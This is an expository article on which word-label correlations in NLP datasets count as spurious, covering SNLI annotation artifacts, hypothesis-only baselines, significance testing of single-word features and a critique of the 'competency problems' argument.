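# Which correlations between words and labels count as spurious

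## What a correlation between a word and a label is, and why its status is disputed

Many tasks in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, involve sorting texts, such as deciding whether a review is favourable or a comment is abusive. Programs learn to do this from examples that people have already labelled, and in nearly every collection of such examples, some words appear more often with one label than with another. A program can score well by relying on those words, even if the task was designed to test a different skill. Researchers call such an association a spurious correlation when they think a program should not rely on it. They disagree about which associations count as spurious, partly because counting words can reveal an association but not why it exists.

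### Counting words in six sentences

Here is an invented dataset of six restaurant reviews. The answer attached to each review is its label.

| | Review | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pizza was amazing. | positive |
| 2 | The pizza was fresh and cheap. | positive |
| 3 | What an amazing evening. | positive |
| 4 | The pizza was not amazing. | negative |
| 5 | The soup was cold. | negative |
| 6 | The waiter forgot us. | negative |

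A classifier is a program that takes a text and returns a label. Training a classifier means adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels of the examples as closely as possible. Training uses features, which are properties of a text that one can check separately, such as whether it contains a certain word, how long it is, or whether it ends in a question mark. A single word treated as a feature, regardless of its context, is a unigram. Reviews 1 and 4 both have the unigram "amazing", although "not" reverses its meaning in review 4.

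A feature correlates with a label when the label's distribution among texts with the feature differs from its distribution overall. Half of the six reviews are positive, so p(positive) = 1/2. "Amazing" occurs in reviews 1, 3 and 4, two of which are positive, so p(positive | amazing) = 2/3 (the bar means "given"). "Pizza" occurs in reviews 1, 2 and 4, two of which are positive, so p(positive | pizza) is also 2/3. Both words therefore correlate equally with "positive". "Was" occurs in two positive and two negative reviews, which is the overall proportion, so it correlates with neither label.

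The correlation is calculated the same way for "amazing" and "pizza", but most readers would distinguish between them. Praise is part of what "amazing" means, while the pizza in these reviews happened to be good more often than not. Eisenstein (2022) uses the same two words to draw this contrast in *Informativeness and Invariance*, since it is easy to imagine diners who dislike pizza but hard to imagine diners who use "amazing" as a complaint.

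These counts are too small to prove anything. "Not" occurs only once, in a negative review, so p(negative | not) = 1. Researchers who search real datasets for suspect words use the same ratio but also account for how often each word occurs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), for instance, weights each pairing of a phrase and a label by the logarithm of its count, so a pairing that occurs once gets a weight of log 1 = 0.

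### The three tasks

Most of the argument about word correlations concerns three tasks.

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). Samuel Bowman and colleagues introduced the Stanford dataset SNLI in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). To build it, paid online workers read an image caption and wrote a hypothesis for each label. *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes a similar procedure for the later dataset MNLI, which took its premises from nine sources of written and spoken English.

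In sentiment analysis, a system classifies a text as expressing a favourable or unfavourable opinion. The texts are usually film reviews, as in the datasets SST-2 and IMDB.

A toxic-comment detection system decides whether an online comment is abusive. One standard dataset is CivilComments-WILDS, which has about 269,000 training comments and annotations for eight demographic identities. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses it alongside MNLI and the two film-review sets.

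### How a high score can hide a bad rule

Researchers usually test a classifier by training it on part of a dataset and measuring its accuracy on the rest. Both parts come from the same distribution, meaning the same mixture of texts and labels in the same proportions. Any correlation in the training part will therefore also be in the test part.

Suppose a town has a good pizzeria and a poor soup bar, each with 500 reviews. The pizzeria has 450 positive reviews and the soup bar has 50. A classifier that answers "positive" whenever it finds the word "pizza" and "negative" otherwise is right 900 times in 1,000. It will again score about 90% on new reviews from the same town, but so might a classifier that uses whole sentences and makes occasional mistakes, so the score doesn't distinguish them. In a second town, where the pizzeria has 50 positive reviews out of 500 and the soup bar has 450,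 the pizza rule scores 10%. This kind of change between the training texts and later texts is called a distribution shift.

Even in the first town, the rule fails on all 50 negative pizza reviews and all 50 positive soup reviews. To detect such failures, researchers often divide the test texts by both label and feature and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Ordinary training aims for low average error, which can leave high error on small groups. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that a model trained this way will prioritize a feature that correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the alternatives.

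Such rules work on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls them shortcuts. In a well-known case, described in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024), Zech and colleagues trained a system to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from American hospitals and found that it had picked up on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals placed the token slightly differently, so its position helped to predict how common the disease was at each hospital.

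The same type of shortcut can arise when a language model learns to write answers. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) gives the example of training data in which 90% of the correct answers contain an irrelevant date. A model could learn to associate dates with correctness and add them to answers that don't need them.

### Confounders, interventions and the older meaning of "spurious"

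When the moon is full, nights are brighter and the sea rises and falls further than usual. Brightness and tidal range are therefore correlated, although neither affects the other. The phase of the moon affects both, which makes it a confounder, a common cause that produces a correlation between two things. One way to check for a causal link is to imagine an intervention, in which somebody directly changes one thing and leaves everything else alone. For example, holding back the tide with a barrier would not make the night darker, so tidal range does not affect brightness.

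Statisticians have long called a correlation "spurious" when it arises by coincidence or because of a third variable. Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, traces the distinction between genuine and spurious correlations to Karl Pearson and G. Udny Yule, two founders of the field. For the causal sense, Eisenstein cites a 1954 work by the social scientist Herbert Simon, who studied whether the relation between two variables persists once a third is taken into account. In the simplified moon example, tide and brightness would no longer be correlated among nights with the same phase of the moon.

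A correlation can be spurious in Simon's sense and still be useful. Bell and Wang, who gave the moon example, point out that the brightness of the night could predict the tide reasonably well, because the moon's cycle is stable. Confounders in text datasets tend to be less dependable. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that detects diagnoses in patient records from several hospitals. The hospital is a confounder because hospitals differ both in how common the condition is and in how their staff write. Formatting marks and boilerplate text therefore help predict the diagnosis in records from these hospitals, but not in records from a hospital outside the training data. The matching intervention changes the hospital, and with it the style of the record, while keeping the diagnosis fixed. A sound classifier would give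 the same answer before and after the change.

We can also intervene on the invented reviews by replacing words. Review 1 stays positive if "pizza" becomes "soup", but turns negative if "amazing" becomes "cold". Staying positive under the first change is called counterfactual invariance.

Machine-learning researchers seldom define "spurious" in causal terms. Bell and Wang classified 287 papers by their grounds for calling a correlation spurious, counting some papers under several grounds. The most common was failure to generalize to new data (126 papers), followed by irrelevance to the task (104), social or ethical harm (80) and unlikeness to human judgement (53). Only 12 papers, or 4%, used causal grounds (the table's label, "Casual", is evidently a typo). The generalization criterion is incomplete because, as Bell and Wang note, researchers rarely specify which new data they mean, and no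 correlation holds in every conceivable distribution.

### Three definitions in language research

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, find three definitions at work in NLP.

Under the definition that Schwartz and Stanovsky label "ingenuine", a correlation is spurious when there is no apparent reason for it. Such correlations often come from the way people wrote or labelled the data, and researchers then call them annotation artifacts. The definition is appealing because a model should learn facts about the world, not quirks of one dataset, but Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that people will disagree about what counts as a reason.

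Under the "ungeneralizable" definition, a correlation is spurious if it works for particular examples but fails in new contexts, whatever its origin. Work using this definition usually focuses on strong correlations, with strength commonly measured by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio p(label | word) / p(label). For "amazing" in the six reviews, this is the logarithm of 4/3, or about 0.29. The definition sets no threshold above which a word becomes a concern.

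They take the "every-word" definition from *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), which counts any correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. In a dataset without such correlations, p(label | word) would, for every word and every label, equal one divided by the number of labels. That value is 1/2 in the restaurant reviews, where "was" is the only word that meets this condition, and 1/3 in NLI.

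Schwartz and Stanovsky's example words are classified differently under the three. The middle column takes some judgement because its entries depend on which new contexts one considers.

| Correlation | "Ingenuine" | "Ungeneralizable" | "Every-word" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" with contradiction, in SNLI | Spurious: nothing about cats makes two sentences conflict | Spurious: no reason to expect it in sentence pairs collected differently | Spurious |
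| "not" with contradiction, in SNLI | Arguable: negating a premise is one way to contradict it | Spurious as a rule by itself: "The man is sleeping" entails "The man is not running" | Spurious |
| "amazing" with positive sentiment | Genuine: the word expresses praise | Depends on how common negation and sarcasm are in the new texts | Spurious |

"Not" is the difficult case, for a reason beyond differences of opinion. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) observe in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that its correlation with contradiction has two sources. Negation affects whether sentences conflict, and the workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to negate the premise when they needed a contradiction. The measured correlation therefore exists for both a good reason and a bad one, and the term "ingenuine" gives no way to separate them.

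Some definitions still rely on correlation alone. Ravuru and Srivastava count a correlation as spurious whenever the probability of a label given an attribute differs from the label's overall probability. Taken literally, this definition includes "amazing". In practice, they have a language model propose candidate patterns and instruct it to name only those that are not logically necessary for the task, so their method relies on a judgement about the task before anything is counted. They also distinguish between a correlation in a dataset and a classifier's use of it. In MNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high for pairs with the word "never" as for pairs without it, but a classifier trained on MNLI may or may not use the word.

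### The two positions

Gardner and colleagues hold that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single feature and a label is spurious. A competent speaker knows that "amazing" can appear in an unfavourable review and judges the review by how its words combine. They argue that testing whether a machine can do the same requires removing every correlation that would let it find the answer from one word.

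Eisenstein holds that individual words almost always correlate with labels, even in circumstances that nobody would reasonably call biased. Identifying the correlations that threaten a system's reliability therefore requires knowledge of the task and of how the data arose. Joshi and colleagues add that the right answer sometimes depends on a word such as "not", and that a model should use that word too, as long as it also uses the rest of the sentence.

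## Words that reveal the answer in the SNLI inference dataset

Proponents of the two positions largely agree about SNLI. Few researchers would argue that the word "cat" is evidence that two sentences contradict each other, and Gardner and colleagues note that many already share their view of single words in NLI. Researchers also know in some detail how SNLI's correlations arose, and several teams have tested whether classifiers depend on them.

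### How the workers wrote SNLI

SNLI's premises are literal photo captions from the Flickr30k dataset. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the hypotheses without seeing the photos. According to *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, the instructions were to write one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The examples given for "Two dogs are running through a field" were "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

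About 2,500 workers contributed to some 570,000 pairs. Because they wrote one hypothesis for each label, the labels are nearly balanced, and a classifier that always gives the same label is right about a third of the time. The labels are mostly sound. Four other workers judged each of about 57,000 pairs, and for 98% of those pairs, at least three of the five people, counting the writer, chose the same label.

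### Answering without the premise

"The man is sleeping" is true of some photos and false of others, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than chance. Two teams tested this in 2018. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, a simple program that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

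Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, adapted the InferSent neural network to read only hypotheses and ran it on ten datasets. Five of them show the range of results. The MNLI figures come from development data and the others from test data.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Accuracy from hypothesis alone | Accuracy from always choosing the most common label |
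|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences, and workers then judged the pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified captions of the same photo or another one, which workers then judged | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| SPR | Templates turned an older dataset into sentence pairs | 86.6% | 65.4% |

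The relative gain was largest on datasets where workers wrote a sentence to fit a given label. On SICK and MPE, where people only judged existing sentence pairs, the network predicted the most common label. These two datasets have only about 10,000 pairs each, which may explain part of the difference.

SPR's high score has another source. Its hypotheses state, for example, that somebody or something was sentient in an event. The network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient" without seeing the premise, because experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of bias. It reflects real-world regularities, which a system that understands language may reasonably know, but these examples don't test whether it can draw an inference from a premise.

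### How "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" came to signal contradiction

SNLI's regularities have more to do with the workers' habits. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* reports that "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training data, almost always in a contradiction. "Is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, 86% of them in contradictions, and "a cat" occurs 1,718 times, 85% in contradictions.

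A worker who needs a false caption can save time by writing a sentence that would be false of almost any photo in the collection. Most captions describe people or animals doing something, and "sleeping" rules out nearly every activity. One worker wrote "The man is sleeping" to contradict a caption about a man inspecting a uniform. "Nobody" works similarly, by ruling out the people in the caption. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers probably used "cat" because many of the photos show dogs. "A cat is lying in the grass" contradicts "A dog is lying in the grass" if both sentences describe the same animal, which the workers could usually assume.

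The instructions to workers probably also contributed to these correlations. "Animal" and "outdoors" signal entailment in SNLI, and both ideas appear in the instructions' example of a true caption. The example of a caption that might be true adds a purpose ("to catch a stick"), and purpose clauses are common in neutral hypotheses. Length also helps to predict the label. Counting punctuation marks as words, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer, perhaps because workers often shortened the caption to write them.

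These patterns don't make the individual examples wrong, since a sleeping man is not inspecting a uniform and a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the problem to the mixture of examples, which over-represents a few ways of contradicting or generalizing a caption. They warn that deleting the easy examples could deprive a classifier of facts it needs, such as that dogs are animals.

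### Mutual information and the z-test

Gururangan and colleagues looked for suspect words by ranking them by pointwise mutual information. The raw measure depends only on the ratio of p(label | word) to p(label), not on how often a word occurs. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, scores log 3, or about 1.10, and so does a word that occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions. They therefore added 100 to the count of each word with each label. The single occurrence then becomes 101 out of 301, with a score of about 0.01, while the frequent word becomes 1,884 out of 2,084, with a score of about 1.00. This removes accidental matches, but the choice of 100 has no particular justification.

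Gardner and colleagues use a statistical test instead. They start from the assumption that a word has no connection with the label, in which case about a third of its occurrences should fall under each of SNLI's three labels. They then calculate how far the observed share departs from a third:

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here p̂ is the share of the word's occurrences that have a given label, p0 is 1/3 and n is the number of occurrences. The denominator is the standard error, which measures how far p̂ typically differs from 1/3 by chance. A z of 2 means that p̂ is two standard errors above 1/3.

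They set the significance level at 0.01, meaning that a word with no connection to the label has a 1% chance of passing. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so some 280 would pass for any one label by luck alone. To prevent this, they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The result, 0.01/28,000, is about 0.00000036, and z must exceed about 4.96 to reach it. Solving the formula for p̂ gives the share that a word needs:

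| Occurrences of the word | Share of one label needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.336 |

A word that occurs a million times can thus pass the test while predicting the label barely better than a guess. The test measures how strong the evidence for a correlation is, which depends on both the size of the correlation and the number of occurrences. In SNLI, "nobody has" occurs 340 times, almost always in contradictions, which gives a z of about 26. "In the" occurs 33,127 times, 42% of them in contradictions, and its z is about 33. Both are far above the threshold, which is somewhat higher for word pairs than for single words because SNLI has more pairs. "In the" ranks higher, yet guessing "contradiction" whenever it appears would be wrong more often than right. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore makes more words pass without making any of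 them more predictive.

Gardner and colleagues see this sensitivity as an advantage. The words with the highest z are "for" and "to" for neutral, and "there" for entailment. A list sorted by mutual information would put these words below rarer ones that are more skewed toward one label. Under the "every-word" definition they are spurious, however slight their correlation. Anyone who thinks that only harmful correlations matter also needs evidence that a classifier misuses these words.

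### Testing a classifier with one word at a time

Gardner and colleagues looked for such evidence in ALBERT, a language model fine-tuned on SNLI. They considered words that occur at least 20 times and assigned each to the label for which its z was highest. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. They gave ALBERT each word twice, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability it assigned to the word's label.

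For the high-z words, the probability was higher by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. They also tested a second model, RoBERTa, trained on an older inference dataset called RTE, and found a gap of only 2.2 points for entailment. They attribute the smaller gap to RTE's size, about a hundredth of SNLI's, although the change of model could also have contributed.

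They chose single words because swapping words within real sentences would mostly have produced nonsense, and they concede that a model may treat a word differently in context. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, explain that such results are hard to interpret because a classifier trained on complete pairs may be reacting to the unfamiliar input when it is given half a pair. The averages also combine rare words that correlate strongly with a label and frequent words that barely do, so they don't show how much the weak correlations contribute.

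### Whether classifiers ignore the premise

A classifier given only the hypotheses must use clues in them, but one that is also given the premises may not rely on the same clues.

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the leading classifiers of 2018 relied heavily on artifacts. They divided SNLI's test pairs into an Easy set, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a Hard set, which it had misclassified. Three classifiers given both the premise and the hypothesis scored between 92.4% and 93.4% on the Easy pairs and between 69.4% and 72.7% on the Hard ones.

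The drop is large, but the Hard scores are also evidence against the strongest version of that conclusion. A classifier that always gave fastText's answer would score zero on the Hard pairs, so these three must have used the premise often. The two sets may also differ in other ways. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) also found that RoBERTa was much less accurate on Hard pairs. But a crude measure of shared wording between premise and hypothesis did better on their Hard sample than on their Easy one, which suggests that Hard pairs contain clues of another kind.

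Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether models ignore the premise. They compared the classifier to a person learning a task from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat if part of each example is hidden, but may still learn the task properly if they can see all of it. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI twice, once with hypotheses alone (70% accuracy) and once with both sentences (91%). They then selected test pairs that either the hypothesis-only version or a simple word-counting classifier had answered correctly, and rewrote each premise to change the label, leaving the hypothesis as it was.

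One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, a girl walks an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, an ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A classifier that ignored the premise would give the same answer for both premises.

They made 50 such edits for each of the six possible changes of label. RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited pairs was:

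| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

Srikanth and Rudinger describe the accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% for pairs that changed from neutral to entailment. The average was 73%, well below RoBERTa's 91% on ordinary pairs. Still, the classifier usually followed the new premise, even when the hypothesis alone had been enough to predict the old label. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only baseline suggests a classifier might neglect the premise but doesn't prove that it does.

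*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* later reported a similar result. ELECTRA-Small, a small language model, scored 61.6% on SNLI from hypotheses alone and 89.4% from full pairs. The study focused on hypotheses with telltale phrases such as "is sleeping", and used another language model to rewrite the premises so that the label changed. ELECTRA-Small, trained on the ordinary data, answered both versions correctly in 63.5% of cases. The study also argues that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations, but Srikanth and Rudinger reject this kind of inference. A classifier may use the premise to answer a pair correctly even if the hypothesis would have been enough.

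How much classifiers neglect the premise seems to depend on the dataset. Elazar and colleagues replaced premises with others drawn at random, which should usually make the pair neutral, and counted how often a classifier's answer changed from entailment or contradiction. The answer changed in 97% to 100% of cases for classifiers trained on RTE, but in only 47% to 82% for those trained on MNLI. When they added randomly matched pairs, labelled neutral, to the MNLI training data, one model's rate rose from 71.5% to 99.7% while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%, so it had not needed to neglect the premise to score well. They had to leave SNLI out because its captions are so alike that a random premise often still seems to describe the same person. In a sample of 50 randomly matched SNLI pairs, only 70% were neutral.

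### Hypotheses written by language models

Having language models write the hypotheses did not avoid the artifacts that crowdworkers' shortcuts may have caused. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions, nearly unchanged, to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all from 2023. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. A classifier trained on the hypotheses alone reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the model-written data, compared with 72% on the human-written data.

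Some of the same words revealed the label in GPT-4's hypotheses, where 91% of the occurrences of "sleeping" and 90% of those of "cat" were in contradictions. GPT-4 also repeated phrases of its own, such as "swimming in a pool", which it wrote more than 10,000 times. A classifier trained only on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on SNLI itself. The models probably didn't copy from SNLI, since their hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same premises. It seems more likely that the instructions lead both people and models to certain solutions, and that the models varied theirs less.

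The comparison was not quite fair to the models. SNLI's workers could read advice not to reuse the same sentence, whereas each request to a model concerned one premise, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. Proebsting and Poliak also tried only one prompt and deliberately left the output unfiltered.

*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset that tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two versions of Google's Gemma 3 model scored only 21% to 29% without the premise, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. It takes this as a sign that the hypotheses contain no simple clues. The scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because these are general-purpose chat models, and if they were not trained on the dataset's hypotheses, they could not have learned which words go with which label. A model that sensibly answers "neutral" when the premise is missing would also score poorly. The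 tests of 2018 trained a classifier on tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled hypotheses before measuring how well it could guess the labels.

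## "Amazing" in film reviews: the case for treating every word correlation as spurious

SNLI is an easy case for Gardner and colleagues, because almost nobody defends "cat" as evidence of a contradiction. Film reviews are harder, because "amazing" does express praise. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word could be "legitimately correlated" with positive sentiment in a random sample of reviews, but they argue that a dataset meant to test language understanding should not contain the correlation.

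### From the meaning of sentences to a rule for datasets

The argument has four steps:

- People understand a sentence by combining its parts, and each part alone reveals little about the meaning of the whole.
- Context can reverse what any word contributes. Negation, metaphor or sarcasm can make "amazing" part of an unfavourable review.
- A competent speaker knows this and doesn't judge a review by one word. A program that does so has learned something other than language, such as how often reviewers use certain words in praise.
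- A dataset that tests understanding must give no credit for that kind of knowledge, so no single word in it may predict the label.

Gardner and colleagues don't regard the claim about combining parts as new or controversial, but they think researchers have underrated what it implies for datasets. They call a task that meets the condition in the last step a competency problem. The name alludes to the linguistic term "competence", which they use slightly differently, to mean people's ability to understand almost any well-formed sentence in their native language.

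For two labels, the condition in the "every-word" definition is p(y | x_i) = 1/2 for every i, where x_i = 1 means the text contains word i and y = 1 means the text is positive.

Schwartz and Stanovsky give an example with four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no word predicts the label by itself, but a reader who combines the words can label all four phrases correctly.

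### Sorting reviews and understanding them

Gardner and colleagues consider "amazing" useful if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately, but they call it a red herring if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Reviewers mostly write "amazing" when they like a film, so the word's meaning usually matches the review's verdict. A program can learn to treat the two as the same thing, and ordinary reviews will rarely reveal the mistake.

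Film reviews are easy to sort by vocabulary. *A Comparison of Techniques for Sentiment Classification of Film Reviews* (2019) tested three simple classifiers that used the words in a review but not their order, and they scored between 77% and 85%. Adding word pairs, which capture some information about order, raised the top score only to 86.6%.

*Thumbs up?*, an early experiment on 1,400 film reviews, marked words affected by negation because "good" and "not very good" express opposite opinions. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) reported that language models of the time had a basic sensitivity to sentiment but struggled with sarcasm and irony. A program can score highly on ordinary reviews and still misread negation, sarcasm or irony.

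This concern is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which reviews 445 articles on tests of language models, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when construct validity is low. A dataset of ordinary film reviews has high validity as a test of sorting film reviews, but Gardner and colleagues deny that it has much validity as a test of understanding.

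### How selection skews a word

Real datasets don't meet the condition. Gardner and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why, representing human bias as rejection sampling, which draws examples at random and discards some of them.

Suppose a person draws a review from a supply in which no word is informative. If the review contains "amazing" and is negative, the person discards it with probability r and draws again. Otherwise, the person keeps it. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome approximates the effect of many known biases, not that anybody builds datasets this way.

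Let f be the share of reviews in the supply that contain "amazing". By assumption, half of these are positive. The person can end up with a positive "amazing" review in two ways: by drawing one straight away (probability f/2), or by drawing and discarding a negative one (probability fr/2) and then starting again with the same chances as before. Writing p_b for probabilities in the biased dataset,

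p_b(positive and amazing) = f/2 + (fr/2) × p_b(positive and amazing)

The unknown quantity is on both sides. Solving for it gives

p_b(positive and amazing) = f / (2 − fr)

The probability of ending up with any "amazing" review also includes negative ones that the person draws and keeps, which adds f(1 − r)/2:

p_b(amazing) = f/2 + f(1 − r)/2 + (fr/2) × p_b(amazing)

p_b(amazing) = (2f − fr) / (2 − fr)

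Dividing the first result by the second gives the share of "amazing" reviews that are positive:

p_b(positive | amazing) = f / (2f − fr) = 1 / (2 − r)

The frequency f cancels out, so the same r skews rare and common words equally. Counting gives the same answer. If the supply has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews with "amazing", r = 0.5 leaves about 100 positive and 50 negative, so two thirds of the remaining reviews are positive.

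A word must occur often enough for the z-test to detect the skew. With two labels, the standard error is 1/(2√n), where n is the number of occurrences. The expected share reaches z = 4.96, the threshold for SNLI's 28,000 words, when n = (4.96 × (2 − r)/r)².

| Probability of discarding (r) | Expected share of positive labels | Occurrences needed to reach z = 4.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.503 | about 970,000 |
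| 0.1 | 0.526 | about 8,900 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | about 220 |

At these counts, the word has a roughly even chance of passing, because the observed share will fall above or below its expected value by luck.

The paper's formula for that random variation contains an error. A share p estimated from n occurrences has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Here p is 1/(2 − r) and 1 − p is (1 − r)/(2 − r), so the variance is (1 − r)/(2 − r)², divided by n. Gardner and colleagues square the whole fraction before dividing by n. With r = 0 and 100 occurrences, their formula gives a standard error of 0.025 instead of 0.05. The error doesn't change the conclusion, because both versions of the variance shrink in proportion to 1/n and the z-test uses the standard formula.

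### Whether larger datasets deviate more

Gardner and colleagues state in their abstract that realistic datasets will "increasingly deviate" from competency problems as they grow, but their derivation supports a weaker claim. With r = 0.1, the expected share of positive labels is 52.6% whether the dataset has a thousand reviews or a million. As with SNLI's words, more data only makes the difference from 50% easier to detect. They make this weaker claim elsewhere in the paper, where they describe a growing probability of statistically significant correlations.

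They also point out that a random 24% of SNLI has many fewer artifacts than the full dataset. The test would produce this result even if every word kept the same share of each label. With 24% of the occurrences, a word's z falls by about half (√0.24 ≈ 0.49), and many words drop below the threshold.

If anything, a word's label proportions stray further from one half in small datasets, because chance has more influence there. A word that occurs three times, for example, can't split evenly between two labels. A larger dataset may still give a classifier enough evidence to pick up very weak clues.

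### An unbiased distribution that nobody has observed

The derivation assumes that every word was uninformative before people introduced their biases. In SNLI, the selection can easily be traced to workers who needed a false caption and settled on "sleeping". Film reviewers, however, were not writing a dataset. If 80% of the reviews with "amazing" are positive, solving 0.8 = 1/(2 − r) gives r = 0.75, as if somebody had discarded three quarters of the negative reviews with that word. But reviewers may simply have written few negative reviews with "amazing" in the first place.

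Gardner and colleagues count such habits of word use as a form of bias, along with social prejudice and the influence of instructions on workers. But any share between one half and one corresponds to some value of r between 0 and 1, so the model can fit any such skew. A high z is good evidence that the share is not one half, but no evidence that it would have been one half without human bias. Eisenstein makes a similar objection, that Gardner and colleagues attribute correlations too narrowly to bias and priming.

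Context can reverse any word, but that doesn't imply that only half of the reviews containing "amazing" should be positive. If one in five uses of "amazing" is negated or sarcastic, the word is unreliable but still indicates the right label four times out of five. It would carry no information only if reversals were as common as straightforward uses. The paper's claim about language is only that each piece of meaning is "largely" uninformative by itself, but its rule for datasets requires each piece to carry no information at all.

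Joshi and colleagues face the same difficulty but resolve it differently. Under their strict definition, a feature is genuine only if it is enough to produce the label in any context. They concede that this arguably makes every feature in language spurious, since context can always interfere. They therefore suggest treating a feature as genuine in practice if its measured spuriousness is low.

The appeal to a competent speaker also has problems. Bell and Wang caution that researchers who judge a program by its likeness to people need a stable account of how people do the task. Without one, researchers could call almost any method humanlike or spurious. A person who could see only the word "amazing" in a review would probably, and reasonably, guess that the review was favourable. A competent speaker revises that guess after reading the rest, but a classifier could do the same while still learning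 that "amazing" usually signals praise.

### Which features count as simple

Gardner and colleagues admit that the choice of what to call a simple feature is "somewhat arbitrary". They consider words an uncontroversial choice and say that researchers may also want to control for more complex features.

Schwartz and Stanovsky extend their argument to word pairs, because sarcasm can reverse "very good" as easily as "good". In their four phrases, no single word is informative, but a program could memorize each two-word phrase with its label and answer perfectly without learning what "not" does. It would then misjudge "not very good", because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

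Eisenstein adds that one could apply the rule to bytes, pieces of words, words, phrases or whole sentences, and that it seems more plausible for the smaller units, since a whole sentence should be informative about its own sentiment. The choice of unit also matters across languages, because a single word in some languages expresses relations that take several words in English.

### The exception for "have" and "of"

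Gardner and colleagues also applied their test to a problem in grammar, where they made an exception to their rule. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" describes the eating, so it attaches to the verb. In "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti, so it attaches to the noun. They collected such constructions from the English Web Treebank, a set of web texts with grammatical annotations. The label was whether the phrase attached to the verb or the noun, and the feature was the pair of verb and preposition, such as "go" and "for".

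When "have" and "of" occur together, the "of" phrase almost always attaches to the noun. In "have a copy of the book", for instance, "of the book" belongs to "copy". The pair is about as informative as a feature can be, so by the rule it should be spurious. A footnote exempts it and similar pairs from being artifacts because the attachment decision is nearly deterministic. "Of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic constructions.

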